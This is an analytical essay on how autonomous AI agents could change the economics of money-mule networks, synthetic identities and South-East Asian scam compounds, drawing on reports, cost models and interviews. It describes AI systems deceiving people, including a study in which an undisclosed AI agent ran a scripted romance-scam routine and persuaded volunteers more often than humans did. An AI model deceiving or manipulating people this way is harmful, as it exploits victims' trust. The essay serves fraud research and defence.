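# How autonomous agents change the economics of money mule and synthetic identity networks

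## How mules, invented identities and scam compounds fit together

Money muling is a form of money laundering in which a person, called a money mule, receives the proceeds of someone else's crime in their account and passes them on, knowingly or not. A mule account is any account used this way, even if its holder is not a mule. Some are in the name of a person whose identity criminals have stolen, and others are in the name of a synthetic identity, an invented person built from real and made-up details.

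Fraudsters need these accounts because a bank transfer leaves a record at both ends, so taking the money into their own accounts would give the police their names. *Cyber-Enabled Fraud* (2026), a report by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, draws on accounts from national authorities. They told FATF that supplying accounts in other names has become a trade, and that fraudsters increasingly arrange for them before they start. People have done most of this work so far, but AI could now do some of it. Following one payment from the victim to the criminal helps show which parts.

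### One payment, from the first message to the cash

*Cyber Scam Hubs and Human Trafficking* (Andriyanto, Fioroni and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering, describes an Indian police case that includes nearly every link in the chain. During 2024, people in 17 Indian states answered offers of paid online tasks or investments, and INR128.2 million (about $1.4 million) of their money went into 312 mule accounts. Police tied 2,677 complaints to the network, or roughly $500 per complaint.

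Such a loss begins with a message from a stranger. Many of these messages come from scam compounds, guarded sites where many workers, often trafficked, run online scams. *The Accountability Gap* (Pytlak, Weatherby and Scoggin, 2026) cites a United Nations estimate that at least 300,000 people have been trafficked into compounds in South-East Asia. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 145 insiders, describes how the workers write to strangers in bulk, ask about jobs, savings and family, and drop anyone who seems poor or suspicious.

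This step requires identities as well as labour. Workers told Gressel and colleagues that they registered their social media profiles with identities the compound had bought. Phone numbers also have to be registered in someone's name. Andriyanto and colleagues report that the operator of an unlicensed addiction clinic in Punjab paid drug users about $6 each to buy SIM cards in their own names, and that his associates couriered the cards to fraudsters in the Philippines.

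Persuasion comes next and takes most of the labor. In romance-baiting, the stranger becomes a friend or lover over weeks or months and then recommends a fake investment. Gressel and colleagues mapped the structure of one operation of about 300 people, where contact and persuasion together occupied 87% of the staff. Senior staff take over only when it is time to ask for money. This step also needs a convincing trading website (one survivor put the price at a little over $200), sometimes a little cash to hand back, and time from both staff and victim, though the time can be short. A victim in Bangladesh sent a trial payment of about $90, got about $127 back, and within five days had sent some $17,000.

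In an authorised payment scam, criminals deceive victims into sending the money themselves. Nothing looks wrong at the victim's own bank, because the real customer is giving the instruction. The money goes to an account at another bank, the receiving bank, and that account has to fit the fraudsters' story. According to FATF's *Illicit Financial Flows from Cyber-Enabled Fraud* (2023), a joint study with Interpol and the Egmont Group of financial intelligence units, fake trading platforms and forged supplier emails tend to use company accounts, while romance and job scams tend to use personal ones.

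The account often also has to be local. The organisers of the Indian fraud were in South-East Asia, but they needed Indian accounts because their victims paid through India's domestic instant-payment systems. Mule herders supply such accounts by recruiting account holders and collecting their cards and passwords. In the Indian case, they recruited people from addiction clinics and poor neighbourhoods near the border.

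Once the money arrives, the launderers layer it, moving it through a chain of accounts or wallets to hide where it came from. In the Indian network, it left the first account within 10 to 20 minutes. A handler abroad gave orders by messaging app, an intermediary in India relayed them, and operators on the ground made the transfers. Each operator ran 8 to 12 accounts, so about 30 people could have run all 312 at once.

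Launderers use up accounts at this stage. Two measures of how fast are account life, the time a mule account works before a bank freezes it, and throughput, the money that passes through the account in that time. Average throughput in the Indian network was about $4,500. In a 2025 Punjab case, 18 accounts received about $330,000, or $18,000 each. That average is rough, because Andriyanto and colleagues seem to describe the same ring twice, the second time with a similar sum passing through only eight accounts. They also describe a Chinese syndicate that dropped whole batches of accounts after a few days and switched to new ones.

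Mule accounts eventually become unusable because the evidence against them builds up. *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem* (Ahmad and Deodhar, 2026) uses an Indian dataset of 94,063 labelled accounts, 2.6% of them confirmed mules, to show that a single mule transfer looks ordinary. The counterparties and addresses an account shares with others, and its pattern of activity over time, give it away. Both become easier to recognise as launderers use the account more, and adding workers does not change that. The paper adds that most banks still run rule-based systems that miss these patterns, so accounts may last longer today than they would with better detection.

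The last step is to convert the money into something the criminals can spend. The Indian network sent its money to cryptocurrency exchanges, which again requires an account in someone's name. Cash requires people to withdraw it. In a 2025 case from Rajasthan, local people went between cash machines with a stack of cards, and hawala brokers (informal money-transfer dealers) moved the value to Dubai, where associates turned it into cryptocurrency. Withdrawals ran between $450 and $1,100 per card per day. At that rate, withdrawing the first network's entire $1.4 million in cash would take between 1,300 and 3,200 card-days.

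No single gang has to do all this. UNICRI (2026), the UN's crime research institute, describes syndicates that sell fraud tools, laundering and recruitment to one another. The journalist Poppy McPherson reported in July 2026 that Delphine Schantz of the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) likened the arrangement to corporate franchising. Guarantee platforms, which are online marketplaces that hold deposits, let launderers and their customers trade without having to trust each other.

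### Whose name is on the account

Mule accounts differ in who stands behind them, and the difference decides what each one costs to get and how it fails.

Some account holders don't know they are moving criminal money. *Lived experiences of money muling*, a British Home Office study (Jeffreson, Pickles and colleagues, 2026), calls them unwitting mules. A shopkeeper in the Philippines thought she had found a job, and over six months she handled 83 transactions worth about €58,000 for a man who promised her a share of each. According to FATF, she later helped the police trap him. Recruiters have to spend time talking to the people they deceive, much as fraudsters do with their victims, and those people can become witnesses. Some mules are also fraud victims themselves. In Slovakia, a pensioner deceived by an online romance gave the fraudster her banking passwords, and he laundered other people's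 money through her account.

Paid account holders know what their accounts are used for, or choose not to ask. Jeffreson and colleagues distinguish "complicit" mules, who take part knowingly, from "witting" ones, who ignore obvious warning signs, though they note that a person can drift from one state to another. Recruiters have to pay these holders but need less of a cover story. A willing holder can also hand over much more than one account. FATF describes a Singapore network in which 147 people had given up their national digital identities, which the syndicate used to open 276 accounts at eight banks.

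An account opened with a stolen identity is in the name of a real person who does not control it. Jeffreson and colleagues call such people "unknowing". In Austria, criminals opened accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges in their victims' names and then had the victims pay more than €600,000 into them. Criminals using this method run the risk that the real person will notice the account.

Banks that open accounts online commonly ask for a photographed document and a liveness check, which tests whether the face in front of the camera belongs to a person who is present. A recruited mule passes both because the document is genuine and the face is his own, which gives him an advantage over any false identity. Stricter identity checks don't stop him and may well make him more valuable.

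### Why no victim reports a synthetic identity

In ordinary identity theft, the fraudster impersonates a real person and spends that person's credit. The victim sees strange charges on a statement and complains. A synthetic identity matches no real person. It might combine one person's Social Security number, which American lenders use to identify people, with a false name and other invented details. The Federal Reserve's *Toolkit Module 1* gives the definition the US industry agreed on in 2021, which covers invented companies as well as invented people.

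Synthetic identity fraud usually goes unreported because no one finds their own name on the account. According to the Federal Reserve's *Detecting Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019), fraudsters favour the Social Security numbers of children, the elderly and the homeless, who seldom look at a credit record. They spend months or years building up a good payment history, then borrow to the limit and disappear (the "bust-out"). The lender's collectors find no debtor. Often the lender never works out that it was fraud and books the loss as bad credit, as a member of the group that wrote the 2021 definition complained in Security Magazine. The Boston Fed's *A victimless crime?* (2022) describes children who grow up to find their credit ruined, but by then the trail is years old.

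The long wait also makes the problem hard to measure. The credit bureau TransUnion found that lenders had written off, on average, less than 30% of their likely synthetic accounts. The Federal Reserve, citing this finding, infers that the rest were behaving like normal customers for the time being. Exposure, the credit open to suspected synthetic identities, is therefore greater than the money lost to them.

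All of this concerns borrowing. It is much less clear how often synthetic identities are used for mule accounts. FATF lists them among the ways criminals open accounts for laundering but gives no count. The closest case it describes is an Irish one involving at least 60 names and 64 bank accounts, where many of the accounts linked to the main suspect were held under false identities. Those identities may not have been synthetic, because the names may have belonged to real people. Mule networks and synthetic identity fraudsters both need accounts that can't be traced to them, but there is little evidence that they share suppliers or methods.

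### What agents bring to the chain

An autonomous agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task of many steps with little human supervision. Agents can hold long conversations. Gressel and colleagues had one chat for a week with 22 volunteers who were not told it was a machine, and it was built on models from 2024 and early 2025, well behind those of late 2026. Agents can also read web pages, fill in forms, answer email and operate online accounts. An operator with one working agent can start a thousand copies without recruiting, housing or guarding anybody. UNODC forecasts that crime groups in the region will use agents to find victims, deceive them, and steal and launder cryptocurrency, StratNews Global reported in July 2026.

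If a syndicate could quickly double its workforce at almost no cost, it could write to twice as many strangers and keep up twice as many false friendships, provided it could also get the profiles and phone numbers. But it could not take in twice as much money without more accounts that banks had not yet frozen. A chokepoint is an input or step that fraud cannot do without and that defenders can make scarce or expensive. Some security economists have long argued that mules are the main one.

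Obtaining an account is partly a matter of labour. A herder who recruits deceived mules spends the day in conversation, which agents do well. Building up a synthetic identity takes small purchases and punctual repayments, which an agent can handle for hundreds of identities, but it also takes months, and a lender that sees applicants in person needs a human being to turn up. In one study the Federal Reserve cites, only half of synthetic applicants applied through digital channels. Sorting the chain into steps that people do and steps that need accounts is therefore not enough. The cost of each step, and of each kind of account, has to be divided between work that an agent can take over and things that agents don't supply, such as a real person's name, a bank's continued tolerance, someone to withdraw cash and the passing of time.

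## Economic theory: what limits the size of fraud

The claim that mules are the main chokepoint goes back to *Phishing and Money Mules* (2010), by the Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley. They argued that criminals had stolen many bank passwords but emptied few accounts because they could steal passwords much faster than they could recruit people to receive the money. Florêncio and Herley were writing about American banks, stolen passwords and human recruiters. In most of the scams in the previous section, the victims send the money themselves. Agents may also change how mules are recruited.

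### Why a thief with a password still needs a mule

The argument starts from Regulation E, the US rule that limits a consumer's loss from an unauthorised electronic transfer to $50 if she reports it within two days of discovering it. The bank must refund the rest even if she was careless, for example by writing her PIN on her bank card.

A rule that refunds stolen money invites an easy fraud. A customer could send her savings to a second account that she secretly controls, report a theft and collect the refund. Stronger passwords would not stop her, since she has the password. Banks give refunds anyway and stay in business, so Florêncio and Herley infer that it must be hard to send money out of an account in a way that nobody can trace or undo. Customers can make ordinary transfers with only a password because banks can reverse them. For a payment they can't reverse, such as a wire abroad,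 most banks want to deal with the customer in person or at least by phone, and several make her sign a statement that she understands the risk of scams.

A thief who has only the password can't do any of that, but a mule can. The thief sends the victim's money to the mule in a payment that the bank can reverse, and the mule wires it on in one that the bank can't.

Florêncio and Herley work through a theft of $100 in which the mule keeps 10%. At first the victim is down $100, the mule is up $10 and the thief is up $90. When the victim notices, her bank refunds her and takes the $100 back from the mule's account, but the mule has already sent $90 of it abroad. The victim is now back where she started, the mule is down $90 and the thief still has his $90, so in effect he has stolen it from the mule.

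Mules tend to be poor, and when one can't repay, a bank is left with a bad debt. Florêncio and Herley guess that banks recover about 30%, the figure for fraudulent cheques. At that rate, a bank would lose $70 of the $100 and the mule would lose $20.

The most a gang can steal is therefore the number of its mules multiplied by the amount each can pass on. That amount is hard to raise. A mule's bank is in the position of a lender, because it has to cover any payment he can't. It can also call the banks that sent him money and ask whether their customers meant to send it. If the gang sends too little, it gets little use out of a mule whom the bank will soon catch. If it sends a lot at once, the bank may notice or the mule may keep the money.

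### Cheap passwords and scarce mules

The best-known evidence for the theory is the price of stolen passwords. Sellers in underground chat rooms asked for at most 5% of the account balance, and often far less. In one case, a seller asked $500 for passwords to accounts holding $10 million. Florêncio and Herley, in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (2012), reason that if the password thief gets 5%, whoever empties the account gets 95%. Emptying the account must therefore be the hard part, since a thief who could do it himself wouldn't sell the password.

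Florêncio and Herley had proposed another explanation for the low prices in 2009. Buyers in these chat rooms can't tell real passwords from fake ones and have no recourse if a seller cheats them, so they won't pay much for anything. The prices are also only asking prices, and Florêncio and Herley knew of no published account in which anyone had seen a sale go through. The low prices could therefore mean that mules are scarce or that most of the sellers are dishonest.

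I think their comparison of targets would be more convincing if it were more recent. In 2007, the four largest American investment firms, each managing more than $800 billion, together drew less than 1% of phishing attacks, while PayPal, with $12 billion in transactions, was the target of 40% of phishing sites.

 

Fidelity, one of the four, asked its customers only for a username and password, while PayPal offered its customers a second check. Fidelity's protection was that its customers rarely send money to strangers, so a thief who got into an account would struggle to get the money out.

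The 2012 paper also cites a network of infected computers that yielded 8,310 bank passwords in ten days, or about 300,000 a year. The journalist Brian Krebs, who had interviewed more than 150 mules, said that most handled a single transfer and that each was worth slightly less than $10,000 to the gang. At one mule per password, that network would have needed about 300,000 mules a year. The paper repeats Cisco's claim that stolen passwords might outnumber mule capacity by 10,000 to 1, but only as an upper guess. If mules are scarcer than stolen passwords, making passwords harder to steal would not reduce fraud until passwords became the scarcer of the two.

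He and Loh (2026), who work on fraud at the South-East Asian ride-hailing company Grab, restate the idea for online platforms in *Combating Organized Platform Abuse*. They argue that an organised gang can't combine large scale, low cost and many separate places to cash out. Scripts can produce thousands of fake customers, each costing less than the last, but every bank card, merchant account or mule has to pass its own identity check, so the thousandth costs at least as much as the first. A gang that wants to make money therefore sends many fake customers to a few payees. In one Grab case, the use of a promotional code correctly indicated fraud only 16% of the time, while flagging the payees where such payments piled up was right more than 91% of the time. This is good evidence that fraudsters economise on cash-out points, though it comes from two incidents at one company, and the payees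 were drivers and merchants rather than bank accounts.

### Beyond the stolen password

Regulation E covers transfers that someone other than the customer starts. That includes payments by a thief who tricked the customer into reading out a passcode, according to *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator. The regulation doesn't cover payments that customers make themselves because someone lied to them. In *Statement for the Record*, Rust (2026) told Congress on behalf of the Consumer Federation of America that these victims get their money back only when a company chooses to pay. Zelle (2026), the American banks' instant-payment network, requires refunds for certain impostor scams and describes this as going beyond the law.

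So in an authorised payment scam, the bank usually does not take the money back from the mule. The table shows what happens to the same $100 in each case.

| What happens to the $100 | Victim | Banks | Mule | Thief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen password, before anyone notices | −$100 | $0 | +$10 | +$90 |
| Stolen password, refund, mule repays everything | $0 | $0 | −$90 | +$90 |
| Stolen password, refund, bank recovers 30% | $0 | −$70 | −$20 | +$90 |
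| Authorised payment, no refund, nothing recovered | −$100 | $0 | +$10 | +$90 |

Refund rules determine who pays for the fraud, but in every case the thief gets $90 and needs the mule's account. The claim that mules limit the size of fraud therefore doesn't depend on mules being the ones robbed.

Refund rules do affect how hard banks look for mules. Florêncio and Herley expected a mule's bank to be vigilant because it feared bad debts, but in the last row of the table it has none to fear. *Studco Building Systems US, LLC v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union* (Judge Niemeyer, 2025) shows how far this can go. In October 2018 Studco, a metal fabricator in New York state, got an email that seemed to come from its steel supplier and gave new bank details. Studco sent four payments, totalling $558,868.71, to the account of a woman in Virginia who had answered a job advertisement and thought she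 was handling money for estate agents. Her credit union's software flagged that the name on the payments wasn't hers, but it produced hundreds or thousands of such warnings a day and nobody read them. Nobody recovered any of the money. The appeals court held that the credit union owed Studco nothing because it hadn't actually known about the mismatch.

That account moved more than fifty times what Krebs thought a mule was worth. How much a mule can move depends heavily on how closely the receiving bank monitors the account.

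The theory also accounts poorly for business victims such as Studco. Regulation E protects only consumers, and the blog Krebs on Security (2012) reported that businesses hit by the same thefts often have to absorb the losses. Krebs objected to the 2012 paper on these grounds, saying that the main victims were small and medium-sized firms. The blogger jabenninghoff, in *On Money Mules and Credential Theft*, largely agreed and added that the paper cites business cases in which banks reversed the transfers but leaves out the money they couldn't recover. The paper's five examples do look favourable, since banks reversed about $4 million of $5 million. By contrast, Krebs on Security (2014) reported that Tennessee Electric's bank recovered about $135,000 of $327,804 and the company lost the rest.

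The criticism is right about who loses, but the thieves who robbed Tennessee Electric still needed more than four dozen mules, who moved less than $7,000 each. Florêncio and Herley estimated that thieves could take $125 million a year from small businesses, assuming they hit 1% of 1.25 million firms for $10,000 apiece. That looks far too low. If thieves took as much from each firm as they took from Tennessee Electric, the same 1% would yield about $4 billion before banks recovered any of it, but the thefts would also require about 600,000 mules. Despite his criticism, jabenninghoff agreed with the paper that making recruitment harder might do more good than protecting passwords.

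Instant payments weaken a different part of the argument. In 2010 American banks had two business days to release most deposits, and then the mule had to go and wire the money. An instant payment arrives in seconds and is generally final, so the thief no longer needs a mule to make the transfer irreversible. He still needs an account that doesn't lead to him, but the account holder doesn't have to do anything. Anyone with the login can empty the account, as the operators in the Indian network did within 10 to 20 minutes. An account in an invented name is therefore nearly as useful as a recruited person's, and software can do the operator's job.

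Cryptocurrency can remove the need for a mule when the victim pays the fraudster directly. A scam victim, unlike a password thief, can show identification, sign forms and feed banknotes into a machine, so she can make the irreversible payment herself. Rust reports that the FBI received almost 11,000 complaints about cryptocurrency kiosks in 2024, with losses of nearly $250 million, or about $23,000 per complaint. None of that money had to pass through a mule's bank account to reach the fraudster. He still needs an account in someone's name to turn the coins into ordinary money, but He and Loh concede that exchanges with lax controls could make that step cheap at scale.

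### What an account adds to the cost of each dollar

How much would free labour save the people who move the money? A simple model gives a rough idea:

cost per dollar moved = commission + (price of account + labour per account) ÷ throughput

The commission is the share that goes to the mule or launderer. The price and the labour are paid once per account, so they matter less when more money passes through the account before a bank freezes it. The numbers below are illustrative.

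| Illustrative case | Commission | Price of account | Labour | Throughput | Cost per dollar moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do the work | 10% | $300 | $100 | $10,000 | 14% |
| Labour is free | 10% | $300 | $0 | $10,000 | 13% |
| Labour is free, throughput halves | 10% | $300 | $0 | $5,000 | 16% |

Free labour saves one cent per dollar moved, but a fall in throughput of a quarter, from $10,000 to $7,500, would cancel the saving. That could easily happen if gangs let agents run their accounts, since He and Loh note that automated accounts tend to behave alike, which makes them easier to detect as a group.

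Commission matters more than either. Krebs on Security (2010) found that mules kept about 8%, less wire fees. If agents did enough of the launderers' work to cut the commission from 10% to 8%, that would save twice as much as free labour does in the table. It is hard to say whether they could, because the commission pays launderers for the risk of arrest as well as for their work.

The model leaves out stolen money that a bank catches before the fraudsters can move it on, which may be their biggest cost. The thieves who stole from Tennessee Electric lost 41% of their takings this way. The model also leaves out the cost of getting victims to pay, which takes most of the labour.

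### When conversation costs almost nothing

Herley wrote the standard analysis of that cost. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, starts from the fact that most people who answer a scam email never send money, and the scammer can't tell in advance who will. Suppose a paying victim yields a gain G, working on anyone who doesn't pay costs C, and a share d of the population would pay. Working on everybody is profitable only if

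d > C ÷ (G + C)

If one person in a hundred would pay, pursuing everyone is profitable only if the gain from each victim is more than 99 times the cost of each failed attempt. Otherwise the scammer has to select targets. An absurd email about a West African fortune helps him do this, because sceptics delete it and the few who reply are worth his time. In Herley's sample, 51% of such emails mentioned Nigeria.

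A scammer who selects his targets misses some people who would have paid. Herley gives an example in which the gain is nine times the cost and the scammer is fairly good at judging who would pay. If one in ten people would pay, he profits most by targeting about a quarter of the population, which catches 82% of the payers. If one in a hundred would pay, he profits most by targeting 1.6%, which catches only 34% of them. Finding the other two-thirds would cost more than they would yield.

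Agents cut C, the cost of a failed conversation. Suppose again that the gain is $2,000. If a failed conversation costs $20 of a worker's time, working on everyone is profitable when more than one person in 101 would send money. At 20 cents, the threshold falls to one in 10,001. The cost doesn't quite reach zero because, as *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) points out, an AI scammer still spends tokens on every conversation. But at 20 cents, the scammer can drop the silly story, write something plausible and talk to everyone who answers. Schneier and Raghavan (2023) made this point early in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, arguing that far more people would fall for a subtle and flexible scammer than for the king of Nigeria.

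Agents also change which victims are worth pursuing, because they make conversation cheaper. Herley's earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, argues that criminals who put effort into each target must go after people richer than average to make up for reaching so few. Scam workers do this when they drop strangers who seem poor. With agents, months of false romance could be profitable even against someone with $500 in savings. Stealing a given sum would then take many more payments, each from another victim who may complain and get the receiving account frozen.

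Schneier and Raghavan say that the labour of persuasion limits scams, whereas Florêncio and Herley say that mules limit fraud. Each pair is probably right about the crime it describes. A gang can't take more than its victims will send or its mule accounts can carry. Password thieves had more victims than they could collect from, so accounts were the limit. A scam compound has to pay its persuaders, who made up most of the staff in the operation that Gressel and colleagues mapped, and it has no reason to pay for far more persuasion than its accounts can handle, or for far more accounts than its persuaders can fill. If agents make persuasion cheap, compounds should be able to grow at first, and then run into the same limit as password thieves. How soon that happens depends on where they can get more accounts.

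### If the supply of accounts is fixed

If the supply of mule accounts is fixed at any price, cheaper scams can't raise the total stolen, because the accounts are already moving as much money as they can. Instead, the price of accounts rises, as gangs with more victims ready to pay than they can collect from bid against each other.

The model gives the most a gang would pay for an account. With the same 10% commission, free labour and $10,000 throughput, a gang that spends 50 cents finding and persuading victims for every dollar stolen breaks even at $4,000. If agents cut that cost to 10 cents, it breaks even at $8,000. Competition pushes the price of an account toward the break-even point, so the savings from AI go to whoever supplies the accounts. Florêncio and Herley saw a similar effect among password thieves. Anyone could enter the business and copy a good trick, so newcomers kept arriving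 until the returns were no better than elsewhere.

Florêncio and Herley inferred from the low price of passwords that they were plentiful. By the same reasoning, if accounts that can carry $10,000 sell for a few hundred dollars, accounts are plentiful too, and something else limits fraud. A shortage of accounts might raise the commission rather than the price, so the two have to be added together. In the illustrative figures they total 13 cents on the dollar, far below the 95 cents that Florêncio and Herley thought went to whoever emptied the account.

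When accounts are scarce, each one a bank closes reduces the total stolen by the amount it could still have moved. Scarcity also changes how decoys can do the most harm to scammers. Herley thought that people who string scammers along could greatly reduce their profits, since in his model a tenfold drop in the share of real victims can cut the number found a thousandfold. That depends on conversation being expensive, and because agents make it cheap, a decoy does more harm by getting the scammer to reveal an account that a bank can then freeze. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) accordingly models mule accounts as a finite pool that can be depleted.

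The supply of accounts is unlikely to be completely fixed, since higher pay would tempt more people to rent theirs out. He and Loh warn, however, that the cost per account may rise with demand. In that case fraud grows, but by less than one would expect from the fall in the cost of persuasion.

### If agents can make accounts too

Florêncio and Herley considered thieves opening accounts under false names, and thought it too hard to do in bulk. American banks required government identification, a Social Security number and a visit to a branch, usually with cameras, and they soon froze accounts that received stolen money. The branch visit cost thieves the most. Many banks now open accounts online, so a gang's cost per false account depends much more on documents, data and patient work, and agents can do some of that work.

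Suppose agents cut the price of an account from $300 to $50 and the cost of labour to zero, with the other figures unchanged. Moving a dollar then costs 10.5 cents. If banks halve the throughput of each account, the cost rises by half a cent to 11 cents, compared with a rise of three cents when accounts cost $300. Banks would have to cut throughput to $1,250 per account to bring the cost back to the original 14 cents. Closing accounts quickly hurts a gang in proportion to what it pays to replace them, and when replacements are cheap, quick closures mostly add to the bank's workload.

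But if the gang moves only $1,250 through each account, it needs 800 accounts to move $1 million, where 100 would have been enough before. Each account needs a name, a phone number and, at many banks, a face. If agents can't make these, the supply of identities becomes the new limit, and the price of a usable identity should rise as the price of accounts would have.

Waiting periods limit fraud less than they appear to. American banks may hold deposits for longer in accounts less than 30 days old, and a synthetic identity takes months to build. One person can manage only a few such identities, so the wait limits how much fraud that person can commit. An operator with agents can start a thousand every month and, after the initial wait, have a thousand ready every month. The delay protects banks only if they use it to find the fraudulent accounts before anyone moves money through them.

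## Interviews and experiments on replacing scam workers

The amount a fraud gang could save by using agents depends on what it now spends on persuading victims. In South-East Asia, much of that work is done in scam compounds, where many workers can't leave and lose their promised pay to fines and debts. The labour an AI model would replace there is some of the cheapest in the world.

### Counting the workers and the money

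*A Wicked Problem* (2026), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), estimates that at least 300,000 people from 66 countries work in scam compounds. Pytlak and colleagues give the same number for people trafficked into the compounds, but OHCHR's figure covers everyone who works there. OHCHR believes that recruiters deceived most of them about the work or the conditions. Others went knowingly because they needed the money, and civil society groups report that these workers suffered the same abuse.

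OHCHR's number rests partly on its own earlier estimate. One of the sources it cites, *Transnational Crime in Southeast Asia* (2024), from a study group at the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), added the group's estimate of 85,000 people in Laos to an earlier OHCHR estimate of 220,000 in Cambodia and Myanmar. *Scamland Myanmar* (2025), from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), gives a lower figure of more than 200,000, but counts only forced workers. Official records can't settle the total, because few governments screen people who leave scam centres. OHCHR notes that of 6,364 people removed from one economic zone in Laos between September 2022 and December 2024, officials formally recognised 25 as victims of trafficking.

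Estimates of what the compounds earn rest on the same headcounts. The USIP group assumed that each worker brings in $350 a day, 365 days a year, which gives $12.8 billion a year for 100,000 workers in Cambodia and $63.9 billion for 500,000 worldwide. The group also put annual revenue in the Mekong region at $43.8 billion, a figure that OHCHR repeats. This doesn't quite match the group's own assumptions, since 300,000 workers would bring in $38.3 billion at $350 a day and would need to bring in $400 a day to reach $43.8 billion.

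Estimates that assume takings rise in proportion to the number of workers can't show whether labour limits fraud. If a syndicate replaced half its workers with agents and stole as much as before, these estimates would wrongly show its income falling by half.

UNODC estimated that scam victims in East and South-East Asia, Australia and New Zealand lost between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion in 2025 (Koroleva, 2026, *UN Report Details Southeast Asia's Interconnected Criminal Economy*). *Online Scam Losses in Asia-Pacific Region up to $147 billion in 2025* (Tabla, 2026), an AFP news report whose title uses Singapore dollars, adds that most of this was investment fraud. Neither article explains how UNODC arrived at the range.

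The growth in losses is also uncertain. AFP concludes that losses at least tripled in two years, from the $18 billion to $37 billion that UNODC (2024) estimated for 2023. But that estimate left out Australia and New Zealand, and the bottom of the new range is only 2.4 times the top of the old one.

Losses this large are hard to reconcile with the USIP group's assumptions. If 300,000 workers had taken all the money, each would have brought in between $800 and $1,040 a day, more than twice the assumed $350. Some of it probably went to fraudsters outside the compounds, but UNODC's range leaves out what the compounds steal from people in the rest of the world. A larger workforce or AI tools that let each worker handle more victims could explain the gap, but we can't tell which from the totals.

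Quotas also don't help much in estimating what a worker earns for a compound. *UN report exposes torture, rape in Southeast Asia’s multi-billion-dollar scam centres* (Mishra, 2026) mentions a Thai victim who had to bring in $9,500 a day to avoid fines, beatings or sale to another compound. That is 27 times the USIP average, so either most workers fall far short of such targets or the average is much too low.

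### What insiders said about AI

Gressel and colleagues are still the best source of evidence on how the work is done. Of the 145 insiders they interviewed between 2022 and 2025, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors, and 30 held higher positions, including managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found them through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts. For safety, they took notes instead of recording the interviews. Two of the researchers independently sorted the same interviews by theme and agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement).

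The researchers' figure of 87% for the share of staff who do the talking comes from a single division in Myanmar, though their abstract applies it to scam labour in general. They pieced together the division's structure from insiders' accounts, floor plans that trafficking victims drew and numbers that personnel staff confirmed. The figure is also a share of staff, not of costs. About 260 people in the division held conversations and 40 did everything else, but the 40 included managers and specialists, who probably cost far more each.

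The 260 did very routine work. A Malaysian survivor said that workers copied and pasted from prepared dialogues, though they were also trained in how to give a target "emotional value". Scripts let a syndicate quickly put newcomers to work and replace workers it loses, and they also make the work easier to hand to software.

From late 2024, the researchers asked about AI, and all 34 insiders they interviewed in this period said they used it every day and named ChatGPT. Workers used it to polish and translate their messages and to draft replies based on the chat so far. Managers told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of surveillance by the Chinese government. At least three-quarters of the insiders described face-swapping software for short video calls. This seems to have changed quickly, because OHCHR cites a 2024 UNODC finding that groups in the region still preferred to hire human models,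 since live deepfakes weren't good enough.

In all of these uses, a person sits between the software and the victim. Fewer than 35% of the insiders described experiments that went further, such as one worker using AI to answer several victims at once. Gressel and colleagues had heard of software that handled the first contact by itself, but not of any that ran the whole trust-building stage or an entire scam.

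Insiders gave cost as the main reason, saying that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying an AI company for each use of its model. Gressel and colleagues don't say how many insiders told them this, although they give numbers for other findings. Most interviewees were in no position to see the bills, and the syndicates had only begun to try paying by use. In 2024 and 2025, workers were mostly pasting text into ordinary consumer accounts. The claim is probably an honest account of what managers believed at the time, not a measurement of costs.

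All 145 accounts agreed that senior specialists handle the final stage, when the syndicate takes the victim's money. The stage is short, it calls for improvisation when a victim resists, and a mistake wastes weeks of work, so syndicates keep people on it for reasons other than cost. The specialists also run the fake trading platforms and the laundering. Gressel and colleagues expected syndicates to keep people in these jobs even after automating the rest.

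Since those interviews, UNODC has found recruiters still advertising for speakers of German, Polish, Dutch, Swedish and other languages, according to Tabla, even though AI translation has made foreign victims easier to reach. Scam operations would have little reason to recruit these speakers and bring them to the Mekong if software had already replaced the workers.

### A week with two strangers

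Even if software cost as much as workers, syndicates would have a reason to switch if it were better at winning trust. Gressel and colleagues tested this with volunteers from a university community and its networks. They recruited 36, used four for a pilot, and lost ten of the remaining 32 before the end. The 22 who remained came from 12 countries and ranged in age from 18 to over 65. They were told that the study was about online relationships and that they would chat with two people for at least 15 minutes each a day for seven days. One of the two was an AI agent. Both partners followed the same seven-day plan, based on real scammers' playbooks, and neither could use voice or video.

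On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. It stood in for the fake investment platform, since the researchers couldn't ethically take anyone's money. Volunteers installed the app for the AI agent 46% of the time and for the human 18% of the time.

The volunteers also trusted the machine more. On a combined score from three standard questionnaires, the difference had a p-value of 0.007, meaning a gap this large would appear less than once in a hundred times if the two were equal. The gap was clearest for emotional trust. It was weaker for reliability and for trust in online communication, where chance remains a plausible explanation (p = 0.076 and 0.085). Volunteers sent 70–80% of their messages to the machine, and several described it as a good listener.

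Some participants had doubts, usually because their partner seemed to know too much, but a simple excuse reassured them. After the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. It may also mean that people can spot an agent once they know to look for one, in which case a warning early in the conversation might help.

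The compliance result is weaker than the percentages make it look. In a group of 22, about ten people installed the machine's app and four installed the human's. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant, but an exact test that compares each volunteer's two answers would reach the usual 5% threshold only if everyone who installed the human's app had also installed the machine's. The two requests also differed, with the human recommending a puzzle app and the machine a productivity app, each with a different story. Some volunteers may have preferred one app to the other.

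The human partners were university recruits who had six hours of training over two days. Real scam workers have months of practice and face punishment if they fail, so the agent's lead over an experienced scammer is probably smaller than its lead in the trial. Other features of the trial would have reduced the agent's lead. The volunteers were mostly graduates and probably more comfortable online than the usual victims, and the agent ran on older models.

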